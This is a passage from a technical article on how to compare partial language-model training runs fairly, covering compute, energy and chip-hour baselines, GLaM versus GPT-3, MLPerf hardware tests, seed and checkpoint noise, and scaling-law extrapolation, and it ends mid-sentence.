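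|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 2.020 | Dense |
| Chip-hours | 253,000 | 1.25 trillion | 2.007 | Dense |
| Energy | 303 MWh | 1.5 trillion | 1.997 | Sparse |
| Compute | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 trillion | 1.980 | Sparse |

The developer can also compare what each model needs to reach the same loss of 2.00. The sparse model needs 1.41 trillion tokens. It uses 29 per cent fewer FLOP and 6 per cent less energy than the dense model, but 13 per cent more chip-hours.

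The quantity to hold equal depends on what the developer needs to know. Comparing at equal tokens suits a developer short of good training text. Comparing at equal FLOP suits a new idea whose software is not yet tuned, because it ignores how well a design uses the chips. But developers pay for chip-hours, and on that measure the dense model is better value here, even though it does twice the arithmetic per token. Emissions are a poor basis for choosing between designs, because moving a run to a cleaner grid lowers its emissions without changing the model.

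Comparing models at equal tokens or at equal chip-hours often gives the same winner, and readers can check this when a study publishes both loss and speed. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model on about 1 billion tokens with each of two optimisers, the rules that turn errors into parameter updates. The model reached a validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) of 2.856 with AdamW, at 159,500 tokens per second on each GPU, and 2.710 with Muon, at 154,800. AdamW would process 3 per cent more tokens in the same chip-hours, which would lower its loss by about 0.01 according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Muon's loss is lower by about 0.15, so it wins either way. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), which designs a model around Google's TPUs, includes a comparison at equal chip-hours.

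The training text has to match too. In its tests of alternatives to standard attention, *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) changes only the part under test. Every model in a comparison has the same text, tokeniser (the software that cuts text into tokens), optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seed. *Complex KDA* (2026) reports one set of models trained on 15 billion tokens of one dataset and another trained on 45 billion tokens of a second, and warns that comparing across the two sets can't isolate the effect of the architecture. Equal token counts can also represent different amounts of text, because a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary usually fits more text into each token.

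### GLaM at 280 billion tokens

Google's GLaM, trained in 2021, shows how much depends on these choices. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which it uses 96.6 billion for each token. The paper compares the model with GPT-3 on 29 tasks that OpenAI had used. Some tasks involve understanding text and others generating it, and the models attempted each kind with no worked examples, one, or a few, making six settings.

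After training on 280 billion tokens, GLaM beat GPT-3 by large margins in four of six settings and matched it in a fifth, generating text with no examples in the prompt. The GLaM paper's text doesn't discuss the sixth, understanding text with a few examples. Google kept training GLaM to 600 billion tokens, and its average score was then higher than GPT-3's in all six settings.

| | GPT-3 | GLaM at 280 billion | GLaM at 600 billion |
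|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 billion | 280 billion | 600 billion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1.62 × 10²³ | 3.48 × 10²³ |
| Energy (MWh) | 1,287 | 213 | 456 |
| Emissions (tCO2e) | 552 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

GLaM's energy at 280 billion tokens comes from 1,024 TPU-v4 chips running for 574 hours at a measured 326 watts each, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.11:

1,024 × 574 × 0.326 kW × 1.11 = 213 MWh

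Multiplying this figure by 600 ÷ 280 gives the figure for 600 billion tokens, so Du and colleagues may have calculated the second figure that way instead of metering it separately.

At the point where it matched or beat GPT-3, GLaM had emitted 29.5 times less. One way to divide up that gap goes through the full run:

- The full GLaM run used 2.8 times less energy than GPT-3.
- Stopping at 280 billion tokens instead of 600 billion saves another factor of 2.1.
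- The electricity was 4.9 times cleaner.

The product is 29.5, but the factor of 2.1 is easy to misread. It compares GLaM with a longer run of GLaM. GPT-3 had itself stopped at 300 billion tokens, so training on fewer tokens explains almost none of the gap between the two models. Dividing the gap by cause gives a clearer account:

- GLaM needed 1.9 times fewer FLOP, nearly all because it uses fewer parameters per token.
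- Each FLOP took 3.1 times less energy, thanks to newer chips, better software and higher utilisation.
- The electricity was 4.9 times cleaner.

The sparse architecture contributed nothing to the full GLaM run's 2.8-fold saving in energy, because by the 6 × N × D rule that run took 11 per cent more FLOP than GPT-3. The sparse design halved the computation per token, but Google trained GLaM on twice as many tokens, which raised its scores. Patterson and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that training GLaM only to match GPT-3 would have halved its time, energy and emissions. GLaM was already well ahead in four settings at 280 billion tokens, so it had probably matched GPT-3 earlier, and stopping then may have saved more than half.

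The factor of 4.9 depends partly on accounting. Du and colleagues call their 0.088 tonnes per MWh a net figure, while Patterson and colleagues use the same number for the same data centre and call the resulting emissions gross. The 2022 paper's gross figures exclude yearly renewable purchases but reflect Google's hour-by-hour method, which the 2021 paper used for its net figures. Both labels therefore probably refer to the same number, which already counts clean power matched by the hour. GPT-3's figure is a grid average. If GLaM's figure were also a grid average, for Oklahoma, where Google trained it, the factor could be considerably smaller. The sixfold difference in energy does not depend on these accounting choices.

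GLaM and GPT-3 differ in their training text as well as their architecture. Google filtered GLaM's text for quality, and showed with a smaller model that the filtering alone improved scores. The dense models that Du and colleagues trained on the same text with the same settings allow a better test of the architecture. The sparse models needed much less text and compute to reach similar average scores, but on individual tests either kind could score higher. With no examples, the full GLaM answered 71.3 per cent of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly, against 64.0 for a dense model with 137 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GLaM scored 64.2 against 70.9 for the dense model.

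GLaM's learning rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of steps, regardless of the run's planned length, so a mid-run score is less distorted than it would be on a long cosine schedule.

### Pilot runs that test a design

Developers also compare partial runs with each other to choose a design before committing to a full run. A large early example came from BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained six models on 168 billion tokens each, one for each combination of three architectures and two training tasks. The tasks were predicting the next token and filling in blanked-out stretches of text.

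They trained all the models on the same number of tokens, with equal compute per token. An encoder-decoder model uses only about half of its parameters for each token, so these models had 11 billion parameters and the others had 5 billion.

Straight after pre-training, a decoder-only model trained to predict the next token, like GPT-3, did best on tasks it had not trained for. After all the models were fine-tuned on a further 13 billion tokens of varied tasks, those that had learned by filling in blanks did significantly better than the next-token model. A developer who planned to fine-tune would have chosen the wrong design from a pilot that stopped at pre-training.

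The pilots in public research are much smaller than the runs they are meant to inform.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Compute per run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Linear Attention Architectures* | 350 million | 1 billion | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| *Complex KDA*, largest run | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, longest run | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| Wang and colleagues, decoder-only | 5 billion | 168 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |

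Even the largest of these is about half a per cent of the pre-training compute of the larger Olmo 3 model. A pilot's size limits what it can measure. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* (2025) planned to compare ways of sizing a model's layers on standard tests, but early runs of 4 billion tokens showed no learning on any of the tests. It cites published results for a range of models on SciQ, a set of science questions, where accuracy stayed near 20 per cent until about 10 billion tokens and then rose to between 60 and 80 per cent by 100 billion. The team instead compared its designs by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and falls steadily from the start of training.

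The third row of the table comes from *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026), which tests a short extra stage of training. Before seeing any ordinary text, the model trains for 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, on artificial sequences such as interleaved brackets that it has to match up. Earlier studies had stopped after less than 2 billion tokens of ordinary text, so the gains they found could have been a temporary head start. In this paper, most runs used 21 billion tokens and the longest used 100 billion.

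At equal token counts, the model with the extra stage had a higher average over ten tests at all 14 points the team checked in the long runs. The team also compared how many tokens each model needed to reach equal quality. On a data mixture called Marin, the model with the extra stage averaged 62.3 per cent after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model needed 84 billion to reach 62.0. The team concludes that the method saves at least 21 billion tokens.

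That conclusion holds only for one mixture. On C4, a collection of web text, the model with the extra stage was ahead at every token count but never matched the ordinary model's score at the next checkpoint. For example, it scored 55.2 per cent after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 55.9 after 84 billion. The extra stage therefore saved some training, but less than the gap between checkpoints. An equal-quality comparison is only as precise as the checkpoint spacing, and it needs scores whose noise is small compared with the gain from one checkpoint to the next.

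### Comparing chips on a slice of training

Unlike comparisons between models, hardware comparisons hold the model and its quality fixed and measure the training time. The standard test is MLPerf Training, which the industry consortium MLCommons organises. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) describes it as a measure of how fast a system trains a model to a target level of accuracy. For large models, each test covers only part of a full training run.

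The largest language model in version 6.0, whose results came out in June 2026, was DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters. Under the rules of MLCommons (2026), a submitter loads a saved checkpoint and trains until the validation loss falls to 3.6. Just after loading, the router may send too many tokens to a few experts and fill the chips' memory. The rules forbid submitters from preventing this by capping how many tokens an expert accepts.

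The target has to be a level of quality, not a number of tokens, because some ways of processing tokens faster, such as coarser number formats and very large batches, teach the model less per token. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) uses a smaller MLPerf test to see whether training in a 4-bit format can match training in a 16-bit one. The test trains OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B from random parameters until its loss reaches 3.34. The software checks the loss every 12,288 sequences, or about 100 million tokens, so a run that reaches the target just after a check has to train for about another 100 million tokens before timing stops.

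The cloud company CoreWeave submitted DeepSeek V3 results for three cluster sizes, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026). The last column was calculated by multiplication.

| GPUs (Nvidia GB300) | Minutes to target | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |

CoreWeave calls this near-linear scaling. With four times as many chips, the run finished 2.7 times as fast, which is 69 per cent of perfect scaling, and used 46 per cent more GPU-hours. The largest cluster was the fastest, but the smallest was the cheapest. A reader who compares only the times could easily mistake a bigger cluster for a better chip.

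DeepSeek's own pre-training took 2.66 million GPU-hours on older chips, so a slice of 276 GPU-hours is about a hundredth of 1 per cent of it, or a few hundredths of 1 per cent after allowing for the faster hardware. A two-minute run gives a good measure of how quickly the chips calculate and exchange data, but no information about crashes, which added about a quarter to the GPU-hours of the larger Olmo 3 model. A test that starts from random parameters also covers a phase when the loss falls quickly, as AMD notes about the MLPerf test for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

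The test for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, took 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs in the same round, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. That is 965 GPU-hours, more than three times the figure for DeepSeek V3, even though DeepSeek V3 has more parameters. These results don't show which model takes less compute to train, because each test has its own starting point and target.

In the latest round, version 6.1 of November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reports that its new Vera Rubin system delivers up to twice the performance of the previous generation, Blackwell Ultra. That figure is the best result, not the average. Google (2026) published ten results on its own TPUs and on Nvidia GPUs, making it one of the few companies to test both types of chip in its own data centres. Only Nvidia's platform had results for every test, so any comparison between makers has gaps.

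### Luck in the test, the run and the checkpoint

MLPerf also controls noise more strictly than most research does. For GPT-OSS 20B, MLCommons requires ten runs of each configuration and lets submitters adjust only the batch size, the learning rate and its warm-up. The organisers also removed sources of random variation they had found in the shuffling of the validation text, the optimiser and the starting parameters. For DeepSeek V3, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 1.5 per cent, so a 2 per cent difference between two systems run once each could easily be chance.

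Test scores vary more, for three separate reasons. One is the size of the test. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, chance in the choice of questions gives the score a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

COPA, a test of cause and effect, has 100 questions, so a score of 75 per cent has a standard error of 4.3 points. HellaSwag, a test of how a passage continues, has about 10,000 questions and a standard error of 0.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but results on small tests still vary a lot. When Yamaguchi and colleagues compared 3-billion-parameter models on the Marin mixture, the gain on HellaSwag was 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across checkpoints, while the gain on COPA was 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9.

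Another source of noise is the seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. It determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training text, so two runs that differ only in their seeds end up with different scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained three pairs of models with different seeds, with one model in each pair going through the artificial first stage and the other skipping it.

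| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the ten-test average | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Gain on BLiMP | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

BLiMP tests grammar by checking whether a model gives the correct sentence in a pair the higher probability. The ordinary model's BLiMP score varied by 1.6 points from seed to seed, so anyone who had trained only the third pair of models might have reported a gain in grammar.

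The choice of checkpoint also matters. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested each model every 1,000 steps and compared the gain at the last checkpoint, step 10,000, with the average gain over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 on. For the 500-million-parameter model on one data mixture, the artificial stage raised the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint. Averaged over the six checkpoints, it lowered the score by 0.28 points, and it raised the score at only two of them.

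This was the most extreme of the 12 combinations of model size and data. When the team averaged over checkpoints, the gain on BLiMP changed sign in six of them and shifted by 1.5 points on average. The gain on the ten-test average shifted by 0.54 points and never changed sign.

Not all of that difference is noise. The learning rate fell over the last 1,000 steps, so only the last of the six checkpoints had a complete cooldown, and the true size of some gains may change after it. The average over steps 5,000 to 9,000, which excludes the last checkpoint, had the opposite sign from the final score in two of the 12 combinations, even on the ten-test average. A developer should compare checkpoints from the same phase of the schedule and state which phase it was.

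### How many seeds and checkpoints a claim needs

Averaging over checkpoints removes only part of the noise. Checkpoints from the same run share their starting parameters and order of text, so they are not independent measurements. Runs with different seeds are independent, but each seed requires a full run.

With n pairs of runs, the average gain is statistically clear at the usual 95 per cent level if it is larger than

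t × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the gain across seeds, and t is a standard factor that falls as seeds are added: 12.7 for two seeds, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. In the three pairs above, s is about 0.12 points for the ten-test average and 0.6 for BLiMP. The table gives the smallest gain that counts as clear in each case.

| Seeds per model | Ten-test average | BLiMP |
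|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 5.4 points |
| 3 | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 0.15 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

The 1.8-point gain on the ten-test average is clear with three seeds, while the 0.2-point gain on BLiMP would be unclear even with ten. The thresholds are rough because both values of s come from only three pairs, but the difference between the two columns is far larger than that uncertainty.

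Three seeds per model and about six checkpoints are a reasonable minimum for claiming a gain of a point or more on a broad average of tests. A claim about a single test, or a gain of less than a point, usually needs five to ten seeds. With one seed, a developer can rely on a lead only if it is several times the spread between seeds in comparable runs.

Repeating a run with different seeds takes little compute for a small model but much more for a larger one. *Systolic Linear Attention* reports results from 27 runs of a 275-million-parameter model, each on about 105 million tokens, and gives paired differences between designs. One run of Yamaguchi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens took about 1,136 GPU-hours on A100s, so running three seeds for each of two designs would take about 7,000. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore repeated only the combination that mattered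 most to their conclusions, and trained every other combination once.

Developers don't repeat a run the size of GLaM just to try another seed. A developer with one large pilot can instead measure how much scores on the same tests vary between seeds in a smaller model, and write down before the pilot starts how large a lead would count. The variation may be different in the larger model. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' data, gains on BLiMP varied between checkpoints about as much at 3 billion parameters as at 500 million, so there is little reason to expect a larger model's scores to vary less.

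## Judge whether a partial result will hold at full length

Running enough seeds can show that a lead in a partial run is real, but only at the size and length the developer tested. The developer also needs to know whether the better option will still be ahead in the full run, and how good the full-length model will be. A partial run can answer one of these questions without answering the other. For example, if a high learning rate adds the same amount to the loss of every option, the order is right but all the losses are too high.

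### How often small runs pick the better option

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 data recipes, which are ways of choosing, mixing and filtering training text. Its 1,050 models cover each recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size. A full run had 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 100 billion tokens.

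The team treated the scores of the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over ten question-answering tests and three seeds, as the truth. For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 recipes, the team checked whether the same recipe also scored higher in smaller or earlier runs. Guessing would be right half the time. The scores of 150-million-parameter models gave the right order for about 80 per cent of pairs.

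A full run at 150 million parameters takes about 2 per cent of the compute of one at 1 billion, because both the model and its token budget are smaller. Trying all 25 recipes at the smaller size takes a little over half the compute of a single large run. Wrong choices based on the small runs are probably mostly between recipes whose results differ by less than the noise between seeds. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some recipes.

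Checkpoints from the middle of a run ranked the recipes as accurately as finished smaller models trained with the same compute. Every recipe was at the same point in the same schedule, so the high learning rate mid-run probably had little effect on the ranking.

The compute needed to rank the recipes depended heavily on the test. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, ranked them consistently with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ranked them better than chance only with checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter runs themselves.

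The choice of metric mattered too. Accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer the highest probability, so a tiny model can learn enough to raise that answer's probability from 5 to 10 per cent without changing its accuracy. At small sizes, the average probability of the correct answer predicted the final accuracy ranking at least as well as accuracy did. Using likelihood measures like this one, the team correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of pairs on several tests with 0.01 per cent of the target compute, about what it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens. These tests included MMLU, HellaSwag and two coding tests where the small models' accuracy predicted the ranking no better than chance.

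In the last tenfold of compute before the target, accuracy became a better predictor than the likelihood measures. For two mathematics tests, no measure from the small models predicted accuracy at 1 billion parameters. A developer should therefore use likelihood measures to compare very small runs and switch to accuracy as the runs approach full size.

Even the largest models in the study used less than a thousandth of the pre-training compute of the larger Olmo 3 model, and the team varied only the data. The experiments still took about 820,000 GPU-hours, nearly four fifths as many as that Olmo 3 run. Public researchers can't repeat the study at frontier scale.

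### Leads that reverse with model size

Rankings at a single model size can't reveal a crossover, where one option overtakes another as models grow. Wang and Kanamori (2026) found several in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*. They studied how many times a developer with only 100 million tokens of a valuable kind of text should repeat them. That text always made up 80 per cent of the training tokens and general web text the rest, so more repetitions meant a longer run. Every run completed its own learning-rate schedule, so truncated schedules can't explain the results.

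On text from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 repetitions than after 24. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 nat higher after 36 repetitions than after 24 (a nat is the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms). On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, 16 repetitions gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters, but a higher loss at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions gave a loss about 0.5 nat lower than 16 and took half the tokens. The 8-repetition runs had the lower loss in all twelve pairs of seeds.

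Repetition has two opposing effects. It gives the model more training, but it also raises the loss on new text of the same kind, and this harm grows with model size. Wang and Kanamori's simplest formula for a model with N parameters and r repetitions is

loss = A + B ÷ √r + P × N × r

A, B and P are constants fitted to the data, although A differs for each model size. The best number of repetitions balances the two effects, and by this formula it is proportional to N^(−2/3). A model ten times larger should therefore be trained with about 4.6 times fewer repetitions. The formula worked well for moderate jumps in model size, but for Proof-Pile-2 at 520 million parameters it gave 4 repetitions when 8 were better.

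Running more seeds at the small size measures one option's lead at that size more precisely, but it doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. The result at full size also depends on how much each option's loss changes as the model grows, which can't be measured at a single size.

Wang and Kanamori recommend testing several small model sizes and keeping three candidates instead of one. At 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, they measured how far each repetition count's loss was above the lowest loss at that size, then fitted a trend against model size and extrapolated it. On both biomedical papers and court decisions, the three candidates they kept included the best of the seven repetition counts tested at 520 million parameters. The best of the three beat the count that won at 80 million parameters by 0.85 nat on the papers and 2.49 on the court decisions. They estimate that this procedure, including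 the small runs, takes about 66 per cent less compute than testing all seven counts at 520 million parameters.

### Leads that reverse with the length of training

A ranking can also change while the model stays the same size. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They compared training on a whole pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the best-matched 10 per cent.

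After 128 million training samples, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the model trained on the whole pool, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on the whole pool was better. By then the filtered model had seen each of its pairs more than 30 times and was learning little from them. The best filtering threshold also depended on training length. At 32 million samples, keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent of the pool worked best and keeping the top 40 per cent worked worst. At 640 million samples, the order was reversed.

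A developer planning a run of 640 million samples could have tested both datasets at a fifth of that length, found a lead far larger than any noise, and chosen the wrong dataset. Language models usually repeat their data much less than CLIP models do, so they face less of this risk. The risk grows with stricter filtering, because a smaller dataset repeats sooner.

Some rankings settle early in training. In *Super Apriel*, Ostapenko, Li and colleagues (2026) built a 15-billion-parameter model in which each of 48 layers has four interchangeable ways of relating tokens, from full attention to substitutes that need less compute. They scored 1,000 random combinations at successive checkpoints. The ranking at the earliest checkpoint had a Spearman correlation above 0.98 with the final ranking, where 1 means an identical order. They found the same in a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

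The agreement was weaker among the best combinations, the ones a developer would choose from. In the small model, the ranking of the best combinations at each level of running cost was stable throughout training. In the large model, the ranking at medium running cost was still changing about 70 per cent of the way through. More than half of the top ten at an early checkpoint were still in the top ten at the end, so an early choice would have been reasonable but often not the best. Ostapenko and colleagues conclude that lessons from the small model don't transfer well to the large one. They trained the substitutes to imitate a finished model whose other parameters stayed frozen, so rankings may be less stable among models trained from scratch.

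### Using pilots to find faults

*No Second Run* (2026), by the developers SII and Xinxu AI, describes pilot runs used mainly to find faults. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 11.8 trillion tokens. Before the main run, it stopped one pilot at 1 trillion tokens and another at 3 trillion. Together, the pilots used about a third as many tokens as the main run.

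The team decided not to extrapolate scores from these pilots. It argues that differences that are small at the scale of the fitted runs become large at trillions of tokens, and that a series of small runs is informative only if scale is the only thing that changes. In these pilots, the data, training settings and software all changed between runs.

The pilots did expose problems that small models might have missed. In the second pilot, the router sent tokens very unevenly in two layers, although the average over all layers looked normal. In the first, the load may have been balanced too strictly. When someone typed only the word "deepseek", a pilot model produced something like a secret access key and then repeated a block of configuration text. The team traced this to badly cleaned files in the code data and fixed the processing step.

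The fixes and the new data raised the average score on 22 tests at equal token counts.

| Run | At 1 trillion tokens | At 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 47.78 | – |
| Second pilot | 51.96 | 56.48 |
| Main run | 56.83 | 59.94 |

The main run scored slightly higher after 1 trillion tokens than the second pilot did after 3 trillion, but the team acknowledges that it can't separate the causes of the difference. One of the changes to the pilot settings cut the learning rate from 0.0027 to 0.0005, and a model tested at a lower rate usually scores better for that reason alone.

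The uneven routing returned in the main run and grew sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens. A pilot that stops at 3 trillion can reveal such a fault, but it can't show that a fix will last for 11.8 trillion.

The team also found that the raw model's scores could be a misleading measure of progress. The average stayed near 61 between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, which looked like a reason to stop training. The team then briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 6 billion tokens of example answers, and the fine-tuned scores rose from 65.34 to 66.83 over the same period.

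Fine-tuning also changed the order of the checkpoints. The Spearman correlation between rankings before and after was 0.80 for 13 checkpoints from the first stage of the run and 0.44 for 10 later ones. Noise could account for much of the reshuffling among the later ten, because their scores before fine-tuning spanned only 1.2 points and the team fine-tuned each one only once. The rise during the apparent plateau is firmer evidence, because a second plateau later in the run showed the same pattern.

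Even this team relied on partial runs for some choices. It compared optimisers over 604 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of the main run, with one run for each option. Using Muon for the experts scored 47.89, against 45.60 for AdamW throughout, a gap large enough to act on. Extending Muon to the attention layers scored 48.28, but its 0.39-point lead over the experts-only option came from single runs and had been shrinking during training. That is weak support for a choice that applies to the other 95 per cent of training.

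### Predicting the final loss

To predict how good the finished model will be, researchers usually fit a power law to the losses of shorter runs. For a model of fixed size, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shortens to

loss = E + B ÷ D^β

E is a floor that combines the two terms more tokens can't reduce, and the developer fits E, B and β to the runs. Each doubling of the tokens multiplies the gap to the floor by the same factor, so each improvement is a fixed fraction of the one before. With losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ from three runs, each twice as long as the last, a developer can work out the fit by hand:

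- ratio: r = (L₂ − L₃) ÷ (L₁ − L₂)
- loss after one more doubling: L₃ − r × (L₂ − L₃)
- floor: E = L₃ − (L₂ − L₃) × r ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose that short runs of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens end at losses of 2.100, 2.050 and 2.010. The improvements are 0.050 and 0.040, so their ratio r is 0.8. The predicted loss at 1 trillion tokens is 2.010 − 0.8 × 0.040 = 1.978, and the floor is 1.850. This ratio is close to the 0.82 that Hoffmann and colleagues' published β of 0.28 implies.

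The prediction is very sensitive to noise. The table repeats the fit with the middle loss changed by 0.002 in either direction.

| Loss at 250 billion | r | Predicted at 1 trillion | At 2 trillion | At 8 trillion | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.048 | 0.73 | 1.982 | 1.962 | 1.936 | 1.907 |
| 2.050 | 0.80 | 1.978 | 1.952 | 1.916 | 1.850 |
| 2.052 | 0.88 | 1.973 | 1.941 | 1.888 | 1.716 |

The predictions differ by 0.009 at twice the length of the longest run, 0.021 at four times and 0.048 at sixteen times. The difference at sixteen times is larger than the improvement from the second half of Chinchilla's training. Extra runs reduce the error, but a long extrapolation from three points can't show which of two good designs is better.

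The runs also need to be equally well tuned. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well when they had tuned the learning rate and batch size for each model size, and poorly in their other experiments. To test the fit from the tuned runs, they trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the compute of their largest earlier comparison. Its loss of 2.943 fell within the predicted trend.

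Researchers disagree about how far such a law holds. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 13 involved training models with more than 2 billion parameters, 28 described how they had fitted their curves, and 19 provided the code.

Li and colleagues also refitted the scaling laws, using their own models and data from two earlier studies. Mid-training checkpoints provide many data points per run instead of one, so the team compared fits to the final checkpoints alone, to all checkpoints, and to all except those from the first 10, 20 or 50 per cent of training. Including mid-training checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable and closer to Hoffmann and colleagues' law, but the effect was unreliable and depended on the team's other choices. Mid-training checkpoints are therefore useful for checking a fit, but they don't replace finished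 runs.

The choice of runs could determine the estimated best ratio of training tokens to parameters. When Li and colleagues fit only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimate for large budgets was below 18. When they fit only models trained on at least 22, it was above 22. If a developer's pilot runs don't include options on both sides of the best one, the fit will probably miss it.

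To predict a test score, the developer also has to fit a curve from loss to score. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach on their data recipes, and none led to better choices for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size, although extrapolation can in principle predict a crossover that a single-size ranking can't.

### Why two teams extrapolated to different laws

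The best-known extrapolation error concerned how to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, advised developers to train very large models on relatively little data. Under their law, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

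Both laws have the form

best model size = constant × compute^a

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent a at 0.73 after adjustment, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.5. At 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, near the scale of the original experiments, Kaplan's law gives a best size of 1.3 billion parameters, fairly close to the roughly 0.85 billion given by a square-root law that passes through Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's compute, almost 7,000 times greater, Kaplan's law gives about 820 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed much larger models.

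Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for Kaplan and colleagues' error. Kaplan and colleagues had used one cosine schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and read off losses partway through. Those losses are higher than a run scheduled to end at that point would reach, so short training looked worse than it was. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the error to measurements from early, unconverged training.

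Porian and colleagues tested the explanation by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and correcting one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs and two datasets. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the size of the best model grows when compute grows tenfold, calculated from the exponent for the RefinedWeb dataset.

| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Growth of best size |
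|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan and colleagues' set-up) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 6.8× |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 5.1× |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.0× |
| Match the cosine schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 3.7× |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant rate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 3.1× |

Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run changed the exponent by only about 0.03, less than a tenth of the total gap. The final step still reproduced Hoffmann and colleagues' law with a constant learning rate, so the schedule explains at most a small part of the gap. The size of each contribution may depend on the order of the corrections, but the constant-rate result doesn't.

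The three larger causes all distorted the results of small models more than those of large ones:

- Leaving out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities, understated compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models and 90 per cent for the smallest, so small models looked cheaper than they were.
- The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, so some small models reached their compute limit before the learning rate had finished rising, which raised their losses.
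- With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the best small runs had only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few to train them well.

These distortions shrank as the models grew, so they looked like a scaling law. This can happen in any pilot study that uses the same settings for every model size.

Adding a cosine decay lowered the losses substantially, and the benefit grew with compute, but it hardly changed which model size was best. Similarly, mid-run checkpoints ranked data recipes well even though their scores differed from those of finished models.

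The largest model Porian and colleagues trained had 901 million parameters, far fewer than the 16 billion of Hoffmann and colleagues' largest, and their results concern loss, not test scores. Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants are also in doubt. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tried to replicate the loss formula and disputed its published confidence intervals. Li and colleagues report that this attempt did not recover the original law. The broad conclusion that model size and tokens should grow at similar rates has held up better than the exact numbers.

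### When a partial lead is good evidence

The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it will last. The filtered image data was 7.5 points ahead at 128 million samples but later fell behind. Its lead shrank steadily during training, so a developer who measures the gap at several lengths may spot such a reversal in advance.

If the gap shrinks by about the same amount with each doubling of the tokens, then

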